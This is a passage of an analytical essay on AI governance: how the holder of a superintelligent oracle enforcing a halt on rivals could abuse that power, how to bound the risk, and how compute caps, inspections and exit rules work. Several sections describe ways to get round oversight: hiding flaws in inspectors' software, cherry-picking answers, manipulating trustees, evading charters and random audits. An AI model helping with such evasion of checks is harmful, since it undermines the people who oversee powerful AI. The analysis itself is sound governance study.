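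A more patient holder might not need to break any law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a leading company or country could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by securing rare earth minerals, semiconductor materials or the best sites for power generation before others recognise their importance. "Which raw material will be scarcest in ten years?" is a narrow, harmless-looking prediction question. The company could buy the material through ordinary contracts, and outsiders would see only a firm with unusually good judgement. This would be much harder to notice than a coup, and by the time a competition regulator objected, the company might already own too much.

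Other routes to power need AI that acts. A dictator traditionally relies on supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that he could do without them if obedient AI systems performed the state's key functions. An oracle can't patrol a street or collect a tax, so its holder still needs people. This is only a weak protection, because the holder can ask the oracle to design an AI that does act. The holder might not have had time to build one before rival projects were halted, but afterwards it has years and no competitors.

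Insiders could also hide instructions in AI systems that an army uses. An oracle doesn't run an army, but its holder may well supply the software that inspectors use to enforce the halt. If the holder asked the oracle to hide a flaw in that software, governments would struggle to find it.

Needing human helpers is less of an obstacle than it may seem. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers discussed how Cortés and Pizarro conquered large empires with a few hundred men each. Some mainly credited disease and the local rebels who joined the Spanish, wrongly expecting to benefit afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could recruit allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy. He was describing an AI with its own ambitions, but an ambitious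 owner could get the same advice from an honest oracle.

### Who asks the questions

A company with three thousand employees might let six of them question its oracle and another dozen read the replies. It would have good reason to limit access, since every extra reader could leak a dangerous answer. But the same secrecy lets a faction gain power over the rest of the company. Bostrom notes that the rules for choosing questions, ordering them, and passing on the answers could matter a great deal.

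A faction could get the advice it wants without falsifying anything. Suppose an honest oracle's advice varies a little with the wording of the question, and one wording in five leads it to recommend force. An executive who favours force tries five wordings. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one reply recommends force is 67%, and with ten wordings it is 89%. He shows the board only that genuine reply. The directors could catch him only if they had a complete record of the questions, including the ones whose answers he left out.

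He could also ask about the directors. The oracle might tell him which of them will object, who will change sides if a colleague does, and when to call the vote. The directors would probably think this was an ordinary meeting that happened to go his way.

The company's staff are a further check, because people have to carry out the oracle's proposals and can refuse. But they can do this only if they understand the plan they are part of. An oracle could help its user divide a plan so that one team writes some software, another rents a warehouse and a third talks to a minister's office, and nobody below the chief executive knows enough to object.

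A government has even better tools for keeping information from its own people. It can classify the questions and answers, which would prevent most legislators and judges from reading them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable, because whoever controlled the system could subvert the existing political or military authorities in a "snap coup". That person could be the elected president or the head of the agency that runs the computers. A foreign government that had signed a treaty with the president might then have to deal with someone else.

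Clay Farris Naff, a writer who commented on *Superintelligence 15*, argued that domineering and ruthless people are common and that institutions usually restrain them. He saw this as a reason to want an AI that could refuse a genocidal command. An oracle that declined questions about how to carry one out would be a useful check, because it wouldn't depend on a frightened employee's courage. But somebody has to decide which questions it declines, and if that person works for the holder, the holder can ask them to change the selection.

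### How the risk adds up

Even a small yearly risk of abuse becomes large if the holder keeps its power for long enough. If the chance of serious abuse is r in each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 3%, this gives 14% over five years and 46% over twenty. The 3% is invented. Nobody knows the real rate, and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant.

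The rate might fall as legislators learn what to look for, courts decide the first cases and outsiders get used to reading the records. It might also fall because ten years without abuse would be some evidence that the group holding this power doesn't want to abuse it.

The risk of abuse may also rise over time. The founders retire, and their successors may have sought the job for its power. If four chief executives run the company over twenty years, and each has an independent 10% chance of being someone who would abuse the oracle, the chance that at least one would is 34%. The rest of the world also comes to depend on the oracle's answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy or society that people dare not turn it off. Once hospitals and finance ministries rely on it, the owner can get its way by threatening to withhold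 answers.

The table compares three possibilities. Each starts at 3% a year and changes, if at all, every five years.

| Yearly chance of serious abuse | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| Halves every five years | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| Rises by one percentage point every five years | 14% | 30% | 60% |

These figures affect whether the holder should attempt a halt. The simple model of that decision used a 15% chance that success would end in lasting abuse, which is roughly the risk over five years at 3% a year if every serious abuse proved lasting. Over twenty years, on the same assumption, the attempt would be justified only if the chance of catastrophe from rivals were above about 51%, rather than 22%. The holder therefore has to decide how long it means to stay in charge before it can judge whether its rivals are dangerous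 enough to justify a halt.

Giving up the power after five years instead of twenty reduces the total risk as much as keeping it for all twenty and cutting the yearly risk from 3% to about 0.8%. A holder can at least choose when to give up the power, but it has no way to verify that it has become four times as trustworthy.

### Whether many holders would be worse

A defender of the strategy can reply that if one holder didn't have this power, many would, some of them reckless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither arrangement as automatically safe, because spreading powerful capabilities widely makes them harder to monitor and govern.

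If ten organisations each have a superintelligent AI and a 3% chance per year of abusing it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 26%. But the other nine can resist, so each abuse might do less damage than abuse by a sole holder. Ten holders would commit ten times as many abuses on average as one, so they are worse only if each abuse does more than a tenth of the harm that a sole holder's would.

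The harm from a coup in one country might well be below a tenth, because the other holders could expose the plot, warn the army and refuse to deal with the new regime. They might have no defence against an engineered pandemic in time, so the harm could be nearly the same whoever released it. The argument for a single holder is strong if the worst dangers are weapons that nobody can stop, and weak if they are political. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that spreading capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable.

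The holder could ask the oracle how to escape its promises. This doesn't refute the defence, which doesn't rely on the holder keeping any promise, but it does make a single holder more dangerous than the comparison assumes, since the holder could use the oracle to remove whatever checks remain. The defence also shows only that it may be good to stop the rivals, not that the holder should keep sole control of the oracle afterwards, because several governments could share control of one oracle without anybody building a second.

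### Powers that states already have

States have held enormous destructive power for decades. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't conquer the world. Several governments could now kill hundreds of millions of people in a day. If people can tolerate that, perhaps they can also tolerate the power an oracle would give its holder.

Readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed about whether the United States could have used its monopoly to dominate the world. One thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found domination plausible, but said it would have been hard for any small group within the country to achieve.

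Her qualification is the most important difference between a bomb and an oracle. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons to rule his own country would need the cooperation of officers, engineers and officials, and the bombs would not help him win them over. An oracle could tell him whom to promote, whom to isolate and what each of the others wanted to hear.

Uncertainty may also have restrained the United States. One reader, drawing on Bostrom, suggested that the country would probably not have accepted a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of global dominance. An oracle might find a plan with much better odds, and it could tell a cautious leader when a plan no longer carried serious risk.

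The precedent shows that people can leave great power unused even when they have no equal. But American leaders still faced elections, courts and a free press, and none had an adviser that could explain how to get around all three. The comparison fits a democratic state whose legislators have their own access to the oracle much better than it fits a company.

### Promises made in advance

A careful holder could try to bind itself before it wins. It could write a charter that limits what it may ask, give outside trustees a veto, promise to publish its records, and set a date for giving up control. If it kept these promises, most of the dangers described above would be much smaller.

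The holder can ask the oracle how to get around the limits in its charter. A charter is a legal text, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to be good at finding weaknesses in legal texts. The holder could look for an ambiguous clause, a friendlier jurisdiction or an emergency that triggers an exception. It might not think of this as cheating. A board that sincerely believes the trustees are about to make a fatal mistake will ask how to "resolve the governance problem", and the oracle will answer accurately.

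If the charter forbids questions about how to influence the trustees, the board can still ask when each trustee's term ends, which law firms appoint their successors and what similar bodies have done under financial pressure. Auditors could borrow a method that *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends for testing an oracle, and choose at random, after the event, which entries in the record to examine. If thirty of a thousand questions belong to a scheme to influence the trustees and the auditors read a hundred, they will almost certainly see at least one, but they probably won't recognise it because each question is innocent on its own.

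Requiring several people to approve each question might do better. One commenter on *Superintelligence 15* compared this to a nuclear launch, in which separate people must act together, and asked how anyone could know that all of them were honest. Suppose the oracle answers only if at least five of seven trustees approve the question. If the holder has an independent 10% chance of winning over each trustee, the chance of getting at least five is about 0.02%. If the oracle's advice raised the chance for each trustee to 60%, that would rise to about 42%.

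But if the trustees hold the keys to every question from the start, the holder can't get advice on manipulating them without their permission. A rule that covers only "sensitive" questions doesn't prevent this, because the holder can get the same help through questions that don't count as sensitive. Nor does a rule that begins after the halt, because the holder will already have had months to ask whatever it liked.

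The keys also have to control the machine the oracle runs on. If the holder's engineers can copy the oracle and run it elsewhere, the trustees can't stop them from using it. Trustees from several countries, with their own technicians inside the data centre, would be harder to bypass than a committee that meets four times a year and reads what the company sends it. They would also slow the holder down, and every day of delay would matter to a holder with two months of lead left.

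Trustees could also ask the oracle every month how the holder might escape its commitments, and then close the gaps. This gives them an advantage that ordinary regulators lack, provided that the holder can't see their questions or change the answers. But the trustees have to close every gap, which may require a new contract or a vote in parliament, while the holder needs to find only one that is still open.

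Developers would find these limits easiest to accept before anyone knows who will win, as with rules on preventive force. Once one company has succeeded, its directors will know exactly what they are giving up. They could also ask the oracle which promises would reassure the world while limiting them the least, and outsiders would have no way to tell those promises from sincere ones.

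## How long the halt must last and how it ends

A holder can't sensibly promise a date for giving up control until it knows what the halt is for. It might want time to solve alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend), to build institutions that can cope with very powerful AI, or to let people decide whether they want such AI at all. These purposes take different lengths of time, and a holder that never states its purpose can always claim that the work isn't finished.

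### What the time is for

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on superintelligence would continue the halt for as long as it takes to solve alignment, potentially decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence.

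The holder already has one superintelligent system that it trusts, its oracle. If the method behind the oracle also works for rivals, the holder could teach it to them and perhaps end the halt within a year or two. But that method may not make agents safe, and many rivals will want agents.

Solving alignment also wouldn't make it safe for everyone to have superintelligent AI, because an obedient system could do harm if its owner told it to. Seth Herd, among others, worries that if hundreds of groups each have an obedient superintelligence, one of them may eventually use it to attack, and others may attack first because they expect to be attacked. By this argument, ending the halt as soon as alignment is solved could still lead to disaster.

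According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear that a small group of gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. If superintelligence spread, defenders would have it too, but Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders could stop every kind of attack in time. The risk of spread means that somebody has to check the likely owners as well as the machines before the halt ends, but not that the halt must be permanent.

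That is a job for institutions, which governments would probably need years to build. Governments could test their progress with drills. For example, one government could secretly set up an illegal data centre, with the agreement of a few others, to see whether the inspectors find it.

If the halt is meant to give people time to decide whether to build superintelligence at all, no technical result can end it. Anthony Aguirre, who has links to the Future of Life Institute, argues in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* that humanity can wait for a guaranteed safe method, since almost everyone would still get the benefits later. People who die during the wait would miss those benefits.

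### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and he compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when:

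(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom then lets safety improve over time. He expects the fastest progress just after a powerful system first exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. The holder of an oracle has roughly reached the point where that pause would begin, so Bostrom's model would usually favour a short halt.

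The model counts only people alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Someone who also cares about them could accept a very long delay to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. The model also uses averages, so killing 97% of people today to give the other 3% 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42, though most people would find this monstrous. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances, although by Bostrom's reckoning Haggstrom, at 58, has more to gain from speed than most people.

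An oracle could make waiting less harmful. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. The holder's oracle might be able to design treatments that would achieve this. A holder that wants a long halt therefore has a strong reason to use its oracle for medicine as well as for watching rivals, because otherwise everyone else bears the harm of the delay.

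### Why a fixed cap weakens

Rules for a halt often include a compute cap. *Compute accounting technical details*, in Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, gives an example that limits any training run to 10^27 operations and any running AI to 10^20 operations per second. Because a cap limits only computation, it becomes less effective as algorithms and data improve.

Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year. After five years, a training run at the cap will produce a system that would have needed 243 times (3⁵) as much computation at the start. To hold ability constant, the authorities would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1.

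Scher and colleagues use a threefold rate, but nobody knows the true rate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability rises with computation within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but the three families gave very different answers, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

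Other estimates of algorithmic progress are further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about a 1.6-fold gain a year when data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about a sixtyfold gain a year, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Total after five years | Cap that would hold ability constant |
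|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 10-fold | 10^26 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 243-fold | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 7,776-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 780 million-fold | 1.3 × 10^18 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure describes how quickly other developers catch up with a level someone has already reached, which is close to what a secret project would try to do during a halt. But the figure comes from years when developers published freely and learned from each other's models, so it is probably too high for a world with a working ban. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the improvement may come from better data. In that case, inspectors would have to monitor datasets as well as algorithms, and many developers already have copies of good datasets.

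Lowering the cap restrains developers who obey it, but does nothing about hidden training. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of recent years, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If somebody used a cluster that size for illegal training and got 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each chip, it would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. Methods would have to become about 5,000 times as efficient before the cluster could match a run that takes 10^27 operations today. That would take around 18 years at Gundlach's rate, eight years if efficiency grew threefold a year, five at sixfold and two at sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on computation would probably fail if progress continued until a single consumer chip was enough.

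### Whether the halt would slow research

A halt should slow these improvements, but researchers disagree about how much a cap alone would do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested past inventions by training small models with and without them. Most helped only a little. The biggest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. If the advantage of most big improvements grows with scale, a cap makes them harder to discover and less useful to anyone with a small cluster.

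Barnett (2025) is less hopeful about caps, concluding in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that they are unlikely to slow progress dramatically on their own. He catalogued 36 innovations in two leading models and estimated how much computation each had taken to develop. Developers could still have produced half of them under a cap as strict as eight H100s.

Both findings could be right. Barnett counts innovations, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one helps, and the half that a strict cap would still allow could supply much less than half of the gains. But Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments, on innovations up to 2023, so relying on a cap alone would be risky.

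Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They worry particularly about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors have time to lower the cap when progress is steady, but a jump like that might make the cap useless before they hear about it.

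The holder's oracle could also cause jumps. It could probably invent better training methods with few experiments, and one leaked answer might undo years of enforcement. A ban on research would have to cover the questions the holder asks.

### What inspectors would have to watch

Chips are the easiest part, because few factories can make advanced ones. Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory, but they also have to find the ones people already own. Scher and colleagues would use sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Aguirre would also require chips in large clusters to stop computing unless a remote controller regularly authorizes them to continue.

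Inside a data centre, inspectors need to know whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, then replacing some inspections with tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of banned research.

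Research itself is harder to monitor, because two people with a whiteboard can do some of it. Scher and colleagues take some comfort from their estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people regularly and protect whistleblowers. Many of those interviewed would resent it, and some would move to a country outside the agreement if they could.

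Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make it up. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had come close to the frontier by August 2026, is available for anyone to download, modify and run. Axios points out that no company can monitor or restrict dangerous tools once they are openly released. If a halt began now, Kimi K3 would still be available for good, and people would keep finding better ways to use it. Aguirre's accounting rules partly deal with modification by counting the computation used to adapt a model together with the computation used to train it originally. But the rules depend on somebody reporting the work, and a person who adapts a model at home has no reason to report it.

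Anyone who is going to start a halt has a strong reason to start it before anybody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Until then, inspectors can concentrate on large training runs. After a release, they would also have to control who runs the model and for what, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive.

### Surveillance without end

If better methods eventually make it possible to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, a halt can last only if somebody monitors those computers. Bostrom described the general problem in his 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. Roughly, some technology may be so destructive and easy to use that it would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments could watch people closely and act together worldwide. A method for building superintelligence on ordinary computers would be a good example.

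Monitoring everyone might not work. Suppose a billion people own computers powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, and a hundred of them are trying to. A system that catches 99% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 guilty people and about a million innocent ones, so only about one alarm in ten thousand would be real. The police would have to search about a million homes or ignore most of the alarms.

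The system would also be dangerous. Bostrom's 2026 paper warns that a pause could go wrong if a strong control apparatus pushes the world in a more totalitarian direction. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That defence relies on the agreement preventing anyone from building superintelligence, so it doesn't work for a halt run by a holder, who would have both the superintelligence and the surveillance.

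Nobody has shown that ordinary computers will ever be enough to train superintelligence, and a holder shouldn't build a system to monitor them years before there is evidence that anyone needs it. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would certainly be morally undesirable. Someone convinced that the alternative is extinction may still accept the surveillance, but it would be better to aim to finish the work that the halt is for while training superintelligence still requires large clusters.

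### Whether the holder stops too

The holder has to decide at the start whether the halt applies to its own AI. Aguirre's cap contains no exception for whoever is ahead. His essay would allow passive oracles of roughly human ability, but not superintelligent ones.

If the holder keeps improving its oracle during the halt, its lead grows every year. If it was a year ahead when the halt began and develops at full speed for five more years, its rivals will be six years behind when the halt ends, and their freedom to compete will do them little good. If it freezes its oracle instead, they will still be only a year behind. An outsider who wants to know early whether the holder means to give up its position should first check whether it has stopped its own development, because a holder that exempts itself for "safety research" can make every later promise almost meaningless.

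### Four ways to end a halt

The simplest way to end the halt is to set a fixed date. The halt then ends without anyone's agreement, and the only way to prevent that is to renew it. But the date may arrive before the world is ready. Developers could also spend the last months buying chips and planning very large training runs. If methods had kept improving threefold a year during a five-year halt, developers would gain a 243-fold improvement at once when it ended. The holder could reduce this danger by raising the cap in steps, perhaps tenfold every six months, and stopping if something went wrong.

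Bostrom warns that repeated extensions could turn a brief moratorium into a ban that is permanent in practice. A holder reluctant to end the halt would probably claim a new emergency shortly before each deadline. One renewal may be reasonable if the holder publishes evidence that others can check. A third renewal for the same reason, with no measurable progress since the first, suggests that the holder doesn't intend to end the halt.

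If the purpose of the halt is to allow time for alignment work, it makes more sense to end it with a technical test, because the halt then ends when the danger has fallen. In another of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker doesn't know how risky a system is and tests it repeatedly while safety work continues. In that model, launching sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly does better than choosing a launch date in advance.

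The tests in his model are crude. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would have about a 51% chance of passing three independent tests, while a system with half the risk would have a 73% chance. Passing all three would therefore be very weak evidence of which system somebody had built. Tests like this can identify terrible systems, but people would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

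If the halt ends only when a system passes a test, whoever writes and marks the test can prolong the halt. The holder's oracle could find a flaw in any system a rival submits, so the holder could honestly report one flaw after another for decades. The best protection is to publish the pass mark in advance and let independent examiners apply it. A holder that raises the mark after somebody passes, or won't let its own oracle take the same test, is probably protecting its position.

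If the halt is meant to let people decide whether they want superintelligence, it should end with a vote, because no test can settle that question. The outcome may then depend on whether a council must vote to end the halt or to renew it. If five of the council's seven countries must agree, any three can prolong the halt under the first rule or let it lapse under the second. Someone who mainly fears extinction will prefer the first rule, and someone who mainly fears whoever holds the AI will prefer the second.

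Even without a vote, the holder could influence the result. It could choose when the council meets, supply the only risk estimates, or ask its oracle how to persuade undecided members. A willing holder would give both sides the same access to the oracle and publish the questions it asks, while an unwilling one might keep asking for a delay until the public is "better informed", even though the holder is the public's main source of information.

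Finally, the holder could hand control of the halt to an international body, which would decide when to end it. Aguirre proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the cap as algorithms improve or raise it if that became safe. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, and would limit how many countries must agree so that the council can change the rules quickly. With only two members, either could presumably block a change. Countries outside the council would have little say over a rule that binds them, which is a serious drawback of this faster process.

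Of these endings, only transfer takes power from the holder while the halt is still running, but it would be easy to fake. A holder could hand over the inspectors and legal documents but keep a copy of the oracle, its methods of sabotage and the engineers who run the monitoring software. The new agency would then need the holder's help to do anything. Outsiders could check by asking whether the agency can inspect the holder's own data centres without warning and shut down a training run there. If the holder objects on security grounds, it has transferred little power.

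The holder could combine these methods. It could transfer control within the first year or two and have the agency publish a technical test. Passing the test would allow a vote on ending the halt but wouldn't end it automatically. The halt would also lapse on a fixed date unless the agency renewed it. This would make it hard for the holder to extend the halt alone, but it would let a few stubborn governments end it too soon.

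A halt may also fail before anyone chooses to end it. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would openly tell other countries that it might lift its own pause if they refused to take similar steps. This warning might persuade them to join, but it also gives a holder that wants to resume development a reason to exaggerate reports of cheating. The agency should therefore decide beforehand what evidence of a covert project would justify ending the halt, and have people outside the holder's control examine that evidence.
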